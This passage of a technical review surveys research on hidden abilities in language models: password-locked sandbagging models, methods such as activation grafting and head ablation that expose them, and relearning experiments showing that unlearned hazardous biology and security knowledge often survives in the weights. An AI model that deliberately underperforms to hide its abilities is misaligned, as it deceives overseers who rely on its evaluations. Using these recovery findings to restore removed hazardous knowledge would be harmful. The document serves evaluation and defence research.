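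These locks may be easier to detect than Cedar's. Le and colleagues describe the locked scores as near chance, but the gap in the largest model was 98 points, so it can't have scored above 2 percent when locked. To score that low, it must still have computed the right answers and avoided them, and counting its wrong answers would have exposed the lock. When a lock imitates a weaker model, though, the hidden skill may never become active. The coding locks in their study were of this kind, and grafting recovered 92 to 105 percent of the gap in three models specialised in code but only 39 percent in a general one.

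Grafting also needs honest activations to copy. Le and colleagues obtained these by supplying the password, which an auditor does not have, so the blue team could not have used the full method in the auditing game. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, recovery fell to about 28 percent. The method is mainly useful for showing that a trained-in lock can depend on a few directions.

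Hofstätter and colleagues made a password lock harder to bypass by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal representations when the password is missing. Grafting recovered 99 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance with a plain lock, but −11 percent after circuit-breaking. More flexible corrections also failed, even when they brought the activations close to their unlocked values, apparently because later layers scrambled them again. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. With the password, the model still scored within 4 points of its original level, so an ability can be intact even if it resists deletion, grafting and some fine-tuning.

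The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap when they looked only at the answer letters, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 percent when they counted only coherent answers.

### Links between attention heads

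A lock might also change how parts of the model work together. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for such changes among attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026). They gave four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters 400 exam questions, with a prompt either to answer correctly or to underperform. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together across questions, and they kept the strongest quarter of these links. They then used separate honest data to sort the heads into groups and counted the links within each group.

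The prompts to underperform weakened the groups in all 16 combinations of four models and four sorting methods. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head's links within its group fell from 7.0 to 5.9 percent of all the links it could have. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 percentage points, less than the smallest fall from the prompts to underperform. But the reworded prompts asked for the same behaviour, so the study doesn't rule out that an unrelated change of task, such as choosing the longest option, could weaken the groups just as much.

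Niyigaba and colleagues next ablated the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than ablating random heads did on average, and accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. The benefit varied widely. With five worked examples in the prompt, ablation raised Llama-3.3-70B from 20 to 47 percent on a broad exam, but Mistral-24B only from 16 to 19 percent, which was below its score with no intervention.

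Most of these experiments use prompts and leave the weights alone, so they say little about what fine-tuning switches off. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two of the password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*:

| Method | Base version, accuracy | Chat version, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Five examples and ablation of selected heads | 58.4% | 52.7% |
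| Small trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Five examples in the prompt produced nearly all of the gain, and the choice of heads added about a point. Fine-tuning did poorly, which is surprising because it succeeded in the other studies. Its results in the base version also varied widely between runs, so the training settings probably caused the poor result. If so, a single failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that an ability has disappeared.

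### Do planted locks resemble ordinary suppression?

Ordinary suppression may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a lock can follow one simple rule, while other kinds of suppression may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also trained the hidden skill to a high level, which may have made it unusually easy to restore. Taylor and colleagues add that a model which had to work out when to underperform might resist training, though its reasoning might reveal that it was underperforming, as Mistral Large's did.

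Le and colleagues have some evidence that suppression differs depending on how it was produced. They used reinforcement learning to make a small model answer wrongly whenever a prompt looked like a test. Grafting recovered 99 percent of the gap, so the method isn't limited to password locks. But the direction involved was mostly different from the one in a password-locked model, and both differed from the direction in a model prompted to underperform. A direction from the prompted model recovered almost nothing in the password-locked one. A detector tuned on planted locks could therefore miss suppression that arose in another way. Le and colleagues have not tested grafting on naturally occurring cases.

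Password locks also differ in their training data, which probably makes planted abilities look more durable than ordinary ones. Many of the training examples contain the password and a good answer, so the training keeps exercising the skill it hides. Refusal training and unlearning include no such examples for the ability they target, so they may damage it as well as hide it, as fine-tuning did in some of Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models. If a method recovers all of a password-locked ability but only half of an unlearned one, the method may be failing, or the other half may no longer exist.

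Researchers could separate these explanations by locking a model with a password and then training it further on only the weak answers. Its score with the password would probably start to fall, and at each stage that score would show roughly how much of the ability was left to find.

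## Relearning experiments on unlearned models

Researchers use relearning experiments to estimate how much knowledge is left in an unlearned model, since it has no password that would show this. If the model recovers facts that the retraining data neither contained nor implied, those facts must still have been in the weights.

The score example shows why such facts can return. Suppose the inhibitor of strength 6 suppresses a whole subject, and someone retrains the model on ten facts from it. Weakening the inhibitor makes all ten answers more probable, along with the answers for every other fact in the subject. If unlearning had erased the facts, the model could still learn those ten, but retraining would not bring back the others.

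### Unlearning methods and tests

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. Its loss is the average of $\log \pi(x)$ over the forget texts $x$, which has no minimum, so training for too long can leave a model unable to write sensible text. Gradient difference, a common variant, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

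Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as the rejected replies in DPO and leaves out the preferred ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss for one text as

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)}\right)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\log \pi(x)$ starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent, but shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 when the text has a tenth of its original probability. NPO is therefore less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model.

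Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. At one layer it minimises

$$\sum_t \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2$$

over the tokens $t$ of the forget texts, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. This pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same meaningless vector. A second loss keeps the activations for other texts close to their original values.

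Most of the experiments use one of two tests, WMDP or TOFU. WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, covers what models learned in pretraining, and researchers usually make a model unlearn the biology or computer-security part. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No model knows these authors from pretraining, so researchers first fine-tune a model on the whole set and then make it unlearn some of the authors.

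### Training on some facts, testing on others

The design that set the standard comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. After perfect unlearning of the date, the weights from the two worlds should no longer differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

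$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining.

Deeb and Roger divide a set of facts into five groups of 157 and make the model unlearn all five. They then retrain it on four of the groups, called T, and test it on the fifth, called V. The facts have to be independent, so that learning T doesn't help with guessing V. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help you work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they cut the biology and security parts from 3,260 questions to 785.

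A control experiment tested whether retraining on T teaches the answers to the held-out questions in V, using made-up names and birth years that the model had never seen. After training on T, the model's best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. That figure is the best from several learning rates and six passes through the data, and its margin of error is about 5.5 points, so luck and selection could explain most of the difference. However, the control covers only birth years. The correct options in WMDP might share some feature, such as being longer, that a model could learn from T and use on V.

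Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the models. They selected unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on retained material. On historical dates, general exam questions and WMDP, the retrained models scored at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Even when they applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

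They also tried the method on a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the first half still contained them. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. Accuracy was 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 percent on the retained ones. Retraining on T raised accuracy on V to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when they are suppressed selectively, at least in this artificial case.

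### Correcting for guesses

Xiao and colleagues used the same two-set design in 2026. On the computer-security part of WMDP, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 percent originally, 28.7 percent after RMU and 54.6 percent after retraining. Some of these correct answers are guesses. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

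| | Score | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 43.5% |
| After unlearning | 28.7% | 4.9% |
| After retraining on T | 54.6% | 39.5% |
| Guessing every answer | 25.0% | 0% |

The recovery fraction is the share known after retraining divided by the share known originally, here 39.5/43.5, or 91 percent. One can also calculate it directly from the scores:

$$\frac{54.6 - 25}{57.6 - 25} = 0.91$$

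Dividing the raw scores gives 95 percent, which is only slightly higher. The correction matters more when relearning recovers little, because a model that had lost everything would still score 25 percent, making the raw ratio 43 percent.

Deeb and Roger's figure of 88 percent is a raw ratio. If the original model scored 60 percent, the recovery fraction would be 79 percent. That is still most of the knowledge, but it leaves more room for partial erasure than 88 percent does.

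The RMU model in this example had also become worse in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.1 to 52.8 percent. The model may have lost some of its correct security answers because of this general damage, and retraining may have repaired the damage.

### Facts planted by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After RMU, retraining recovered most of them. After either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the raw ratio was below 35 percent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this is close to the 31.2 percent scored by a model that had never seen them. In that case, these two methods may have come close to actually erasing the birthdays.

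They warn that tests on planted facts can therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. This fits the letter-counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which longer pretraining protected an ability. But the warning is based on a single dataset, and the result depended on how they built it. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After they removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it for those two methods.

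TOFU also consists of planted facts, so the warning applies to it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang and colleagues made a Llama model unlearn 1 percent of TOFU, or 40 questions, and retrained it on a tenth of those. They scored its answers to the rest by how much of the reference wording the answers contained. The original model scored 90. Retraining raised the score from 19 to 45 after gradient difference and from 14 to 88 after RMU. In both studies, planted facts came back much more completely after RMU than after gradient difference, so a TOFU result may depend as much on the unlearning method as on the origin of the facts.

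### Retraining on the forgotten items

The simplest relearning experiment retrains the model on everything it was supposed to forget. Because the training data contains the answers, the only informative result is how quickly the model recovers compared with a model learning the material for the first time, as in the revival tests on letter counting.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this design on Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They applied gradient ascent to 100 successive sets of scientific abstracts and code, then retrained the model once on all of them.

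| Learning rate | Material | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The second row is the best evidence. Unlearning at the lower learning rate had also ruined the model's performance on retained material, but that performance returned after retraining on data that did not include this material. The model had therefore kept most of what it seemed to have lost. After unlearning at the higher learning rate, the model couldn't recover even the texts it was retrained on, so unlearning had broken the model in general.

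Some other results show how retraining on the test material inflates scores. Accuracy on the forget set was 77.6 percent after NPO with an added penalty for changes on retained text. Retraining raised it to 83.8 percent, above the original model's 78.9 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can sharpen a model's features, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on those texts again.

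### Retraining on related text

Relearning on text about the forgotten subject avoids repeating the forgotten answers, but it is often unclear how much that text gives away and what should count as "related". In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the forgotten topic restored more than text on other topics. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR had trained for more steps on its larger datasets. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. But BLUR's score measures how closely the wording matches the original model's answers, so some of the rise may reflect better writing rather than recovered facts.

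Yoon and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on TOFU. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten authors and asked it for their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, whose answers included the missing names. A second set asked for the full names of different authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the missing names, but retraining on the second restored them within a few updates. The second set didn't contain the missing names, and nobody could guess them from a date and place of birth, so they must still have been in the weights.

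They explain this by separating the name from the stock phrase that introduces it, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrases more than on the names. The model may have kept the name but lost the phrase that normally leads to it, which would be a case of the untriggered state. Retraining on similar sentences restores the phrase.

Sentence form can therefore determine whether a relearning experiment finds anything. A researcher who used only the first set might have concluded that the names were gone. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem because the questions in T and V have the same format.

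### Retraining on unrelated text

If general web text restores specialised knowledge, the training can hardly have taught it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that also penalises changes on retained text. They retrained two chat models on ordinary web pages for 1,000 steps, though about 100 were enough in most cases. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions:

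| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The web pages may have included some biology. But if the models had learned the subject from them, it would be a strange coincidence for all four to end up so close to their original scores.

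The unlearned scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because the models often failed to give a valid answer. The Llama model unlearned with LLMU answered only about one question in twenty, but was right on 59 percent of those. Part of the later rise therefore comes from the models giving valid answers more often. That can't explain scores above 70 percent, and it is a weaker explanation for the RMU version of Llama, which was right on only 30 percent of the questions it answered. Relearning restored that model's knowledge, which had been mostly inaccessible even when it gave an answer.

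*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of methods similar to RMU, reports a partly conflicting result. A small number of forgotten or related examples restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated examples did not. The amount of training may explain the difference, because a thousand steps on web text can undo changes that a handful of examples leaves in place. The study also found that retraining on one WMDP subject restored the other, so biology examples brought back answers about computer security. This test resembles the two-set design, but with less risk that the training data reveals the answers.

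Rewording the questions sometimes recovers the answers without any training. Doshi and Stickland raised several scores this way. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found that it worked well against one of eight unlearning methods and did little against the rest, including RMU. But retraining recovers most of what RMU suppresses, so resistance to rewording is poor evidence that a model has lost its knowledge.

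### Neurons that push the answer down

Relearning experiments show that knowledge survived but not how unlearning had hidden it. Yang and colleagues looked for the cause with their gradient score for neurons:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y|x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ to question $x$. If $h$ is 2 and the gradient is −0.1, the influence $A$ is −0.2, which means that silencing the neuron would raise the probability by roughly 0.2.

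A neuron has a different influence at every token of the question. Yang and colleagues take the highest value as its positive influence and the lowest as its negative influence. They then average over the forget set and compare the model before and after unlearning:

| Neuron | Influence before | Influence after | Fall in positive influence | Growth in negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the fact | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
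| New suppressor | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In this invented example, nearly all of the change comes from the second neuron. Erasure would have lowered the first neuron's influence from 0.40 to 0. Yang and colleagues ranked all the neurons by each kind of change, added up the largest values, and found that suppression usually outweighed erasure. They call neurons of the second type "spurious unlearning neurons".

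Here, "neuron" means any single number computed inside the attention or MLP parts. Most of the new suppressors were in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens each position reads. Yang and colleagues think these suppressors cut the links between tokens. If so, many of them may be closer to the disconnected state than to an inhibitor that cancels a signal.

The measure could exaggerate the effect. When only two answers compete, the gradient contains the factor $P(1-P)$, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes. Suppose unlearning lowers $P$ from 0.95 to 0.30. The factor rises from 0.05 to 0.21, so every influence, positive or negative, would appear about four times as large even if the neurons behaved as before. Yang and colleagues did find, to their surprise, that positive influences also increased after unlearning with gradient difference. Replacing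 $P$ with the log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, would remove this factor.

Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. They applied the logit lens to the model unlearned with gradient difference and compared the right answer with a random wrong one. In layers 18 to 27, the right answer had the higher probability only about 20 percent of the time. If the model had lost the fact, that figure would be near 50 percent. As with the sandbagging models, a score this far below chance suggests hidden knowledge.

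Yang and colleagues also retrained their models in two ways. In the harmful version, they used 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and tested on the rest. In the harmless version, they used 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions and replies.

| Method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, harmless data | Qwen, 10% of forget set | Qwen, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
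| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| DPO | 32% | 15% | 48% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |

All of these models started at 0 percent because the test included only questions that they had answered wrongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that even harmless retraining restores the knowledge, but the questions have only three options, so a model with no knowledge that guessed afresh would score 33 percent. After harmless retraining, none of the Llama models exceeded that score, and only one Qwen model clearly did. Many of the unrounded figures are also simple fractions, such as 13/19 and 7/11, which suggests that the test sets were small.

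On TOFU, harmless retraining added only about 2 to 7 points. Doshi and Stickland's results are much stronger evidence that harmless data can restore knowledge. Harmful retraining gave more convincing results, at least for gradient ascent and RMU, which exceeded 33 percent in both models.

### Why facts come back together

Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation for why unlearning is fragile. They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in Llama's activations across the forget set, and that unlearning changes the activations mainly along those directions. Retraining quickly reverses these changes, often by more than 90 percent, while changes along directions with less variation last longer.

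Their theory predicts that the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. If $c\,T_r = 0.1$, a direction with a variance of 30 recovers by 95 percent, and one with a variance of 1 recovers by 10 percent. The major directions are common to many texts, which would explain why training on T also frees the facts in V.

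The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining texts vary along the same main directions as the forget set. The second assumption is plausible for two halves of one exam but less obvious for biology questions and random web pages. The theory is compatible with the suppressor neurons, since many of them acting together could produce a shift along a major direction.

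### When little comes back

A failed relearning experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one because the model may have lost the knowledge, the retraining may have been too weak or unsuitable, or the model may have been too damaged to answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) identifies the last case by checking how much the model has changed on general text. In a comparison of 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points on WMDP after brief retraining. Some of the models that regained little had already collapsed on general text, so their apparent resistance to relearning came from general damage.

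Xu and colleagues found a more promising case, which they call "seemingly irreversible". They combined gradient difference with a technique that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and retraining on retained material raised it only to 46.9. In another, it fell to 27.8 percent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5. Unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set, by 10 and 14 points respectively. In neither run did they retrain the model on a sample of the forgotten items, though in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The limited recovery may well reflect this weaker retraining.

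The two-set design can also miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that ordinary retraining of image classifiers mostly failed to restore forgotten classes, although the pictures of each class still formed a cluster in the networks' activations. A procedure that used those clusters did restore the classes.

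Some researchers therefore look for leftover knowledge without retraining. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy an unlearned model's activations into the original model and measure how much worse the original becomes at producing the answer. They score the result from 0, meaning the knowledge is intact, to 1, meaning it is as fully erased as in a model that never trained on the facts. A model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.08.

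## Comparison with models that never had the knowledge

A capable language model can learn a new subject from little training, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that an unlearned model still had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger avoid part of this problem by testing on facts they leave out of the retraining. A more general solution is to put a control model through the same retraining. The control has the same design and general training but never saw the forgotten material.

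Suppose an unlearned model and a control that never had the knowledge both score 30 percent on a test. After 50 training steps, the unlearned model has gained 30 points and the control 25. Only the 5 extra points are evidence of leftover knowledge, because the control also gained the other 25. Even those 5 points may be due to chance, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points on a 200-question test.

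If unlearning had removed the knowledge completely, the model should gain about 25 points, like the control. A gain of only 10 would mean that the model learns the subject more slowly than one never trained on it, not that the removal was more thorough. Either unlearning damaged the model in general, or something in the model now interferes with learning this subject. Teaching both models an unrelated new subject would help distinguish these causes, since general damage should slow that learning too.

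### Forgotten digits and faces

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, used such a control with small image generators. They used several unlearning methods to make one generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. They trained the controls only on the images the unlearned models were supposed to keep, then retrained every model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much more often it produced the forgotten class.

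The unlearned face generators gained 1.33 to 1.53 times as much as the control, which had never been trained on images of men, so they had probably kept some knowledge of male faces. But the control gained 65 to 75 percent as much as they did, so most of their apparent recovery would have happened without that knowledge, perhaps because the control could already generate faces.

The unlearned digit generators gained at most 0.315 times as much as their control. Gradient ascent gained nothing, but it had also ruined the images. Their Fréchet distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 612, compared with 21 for the original model. Four other methods kept the distance at 25 or below and gained 0.26 to 0.29 times as much as the control. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that these models had really forgotten the digit 1. But if they had, they should have gained as much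 as the control. Their much smaller gains suggest that unlearning left some obstacle to drawing the digit, which could also hide leftover knowledge.

Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images. The published ratios are consistent with a gain of 111 images for the digit control and about 30 for the four working models. That gap is too large to be noise in the count, though another run could give a different result.

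### Filtering the training data

Making a control for a language model takes a lot of compute, because someone has to repeat the pretraining without the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

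The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Their resistance was more than ten times that of existing defences added after pretraining. This is good evidence against the objection that any capable model would relearn quickly, because the filtered models had the same size and amount of pretraining as the unfiltered one.

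Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's representations of the unwanted subject, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Such text evidently doesn't teach the subject. In Doshi and Stickland's experiment, ordinary web pages restored the biology scores of unlearned models. The Wikipedia result supports the natural reading that those models still had the knowledge, although the two experiments used different models and unlearning methods.

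A filtered model's multiple-choice score can also rise without the model gaining the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise a change to the filtered models' activations. The change raised accuracy on other multiple-choice questions, but not on a version where the model had to judge each answer separately. Further training on deliberately false biology often raised the models' scores too. The models may have learned to exploit patterns in the answer options, since always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the original biology questions right.

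Filtering removed facts but not the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but circuit-broken models often still failed. This suggests a test for unlearned models. A model that only lacks a fact should be able to use it when the prompt supplies it, so if an unlearned model can do this for other subjects but not for the forgotten one, something is probably interfering with how it handles that subject. All of the defences failed when fine-tuning was combined with a passage in the prompt.

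How well a filtered model works as a control depends on how thoroughly its filter removed the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with the unlearning method RMU in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, teaching the subject to a model trained without the unwanted documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. When the filter removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, it took 13 times as many. The document-filtered model may have learned part of the subject from stray passages, which would make the unlearned model look closer to ignorance than it was.

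Labels are usually the weak point of data filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how hard it is to label a whole pretraining collection well and discusses an alternative, in which developers confine the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training and then delete those parameters. In earlier work that the paper describes, this method was robust even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a case in which filtering fails.

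### Harder to teach than an ignorant model

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, showed that a model can resist a subject far more than one that has hardly seen it. They trained models from scratch after filtering out medical documents. In some of them, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This table gives the counts in millions:

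| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through filtering, so it had little medical knowledge to remove. RMU still raised the number of tokens needed by 34 to 47 percent. That extra resistance must come mostly from other changes RMU makes to a model, not from erasing knowledge.

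Gradient ascent during pretraining raised the number about twentyfold in the largest model. The model's loss on general text hardly changed, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The suppressed model started with a higher loss on medical text, but that alone isn't enough to produce resistance. In one comparison at 224 million parameters, a variant of the method raised the loss on medical text three times as much but was easier to undo, because most of the extra loss vanished in the first few training steps. The mechanism is still unknown, but it could be an obstacle to medical predictions that ordinary training removes only slowly.

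Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. The filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, too few to cover much of medicine. It probably learned the style and vocabulary of research papers. This would explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens on a test of specific facts. Researchers therefore need to give the control the same test as the unlearned model, since "relearning" can mean anything from imitating a style to answering hard questions.

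### Damage that looks like removal

Damage can make a model seem to resist relearning, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* detects such cases with a structural measure called Concept Fisher. For a set of texts $C$, it computes how strongly the loss depends on each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

It then compares the list of values before and after unlearning:

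$$\text{shift}(C) = \frac{\|F^{\text{before}}(C) - F^{\text{after}}(C)\|}{\|F^{\text{before}}(C)\|}$$

A large shift on the forget set means that unlearning changed which weights matter for the forgotten subject. A large shift on general text means that it disturbed the whole model. The 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that went through relearning fall into three groups:

| Unlearned models | Shift on forget set | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained on the hazardous questions |
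|---|---|---|---|
| Three that hardly changed | At most 0.08% | 0.2 to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, a variant of RMU, NPO, a variant of NPO, and DPO | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first three and last three models regained almost nothing. The first three had not forgotten anything, so they had nothing to regain. The last three had fallen to chance on the hazardous questions, but had also become hundreds of times worse at predicting general text. A test that measured only whether the knowledge returned would have ranked these collapsed models among the most successful.

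Across the 11 models, the shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because the five models in the middle row have similar shifts but regained very different amounts. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the contrast with the three models that hardly changed. The amount regained also depends on how much a model lost. DPO had the largest shift of the five but had lost only 9 percent of its accuracy, so it had little to regain. Dividing each gain by the earlier loss would make the comparison fairer.

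The shift on general text is a useful warning that a model has collapsed, but it can be imprecise. For gradient ascent, it was 15.3 percent, with a margin of error of 16.1. The increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, shows the same collapse more clearly and takes less work to measure. Neither measure shows whether a model that still works has lost the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* makes the same point, noting that suppression or rerouting could also produce a large shift.

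### Two steps compared with what?

Counting the steps to recovery has a similar problem. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a network with about 800,000 parameters until it had memorised a secret string. They edited different parts of the network to make it stop producing the secret, trained it on the secret again, and counted the steps until the secret's probability passed 0.90:

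| Part they edited | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices, which set what attention copies | 1 |
| Feedforward block (the MLP) | 3 |
| Value matrices and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding, which turns tokens into activations | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that none of the edits makes the secret hard to relearn, and that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. The first conclusion follows from the table, but the second needs a comparison with a model that never learned the secret. The unedited model had memorised it, so the two steps it took don't show how quickly a model without that knowledge would learn the string. If such a model also needed three steps, the table would contain no evidence of leftover knowledge, but the evidence would be strong if it needed 300.

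The figure for the unedited model is also odd, because that model already gave the secret a probability close to 1 and so, by the definition of recovery, should have needed no steps at all. Perhaps the first training step briefly disturbed it, or the count starts later, but in either case the two steps don't measure learning.

In a different test, Rupa and Andy did include a network that had never learned the secret. They trained both it and the edited model on background text that didn't contain the secret. After up to 50 steps, the edited model still gave the secret a probability below 0.0026, and the other network, which started from random weights, stayed below 0.016. The edited model therefore recovered no more than the network that never had the knowledge. But a random network is a rather weak control, because it has to learn the language as well as the secret. A better control was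 available from another of their experiments, which trained a network of the same design on the same kind of text with no fixed secrets. Training that network on a secret would show how to interpret the step counts.

### Deleting directions from the activations

Several methods try to make relearning harder by removing the knowledge more thoroughly. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert a projection after some of the MLP layers. If the rows of $Q$ are the directions to delete, each activation $h$ becomes

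$$Ph = (I - Q^\top Q)h$$

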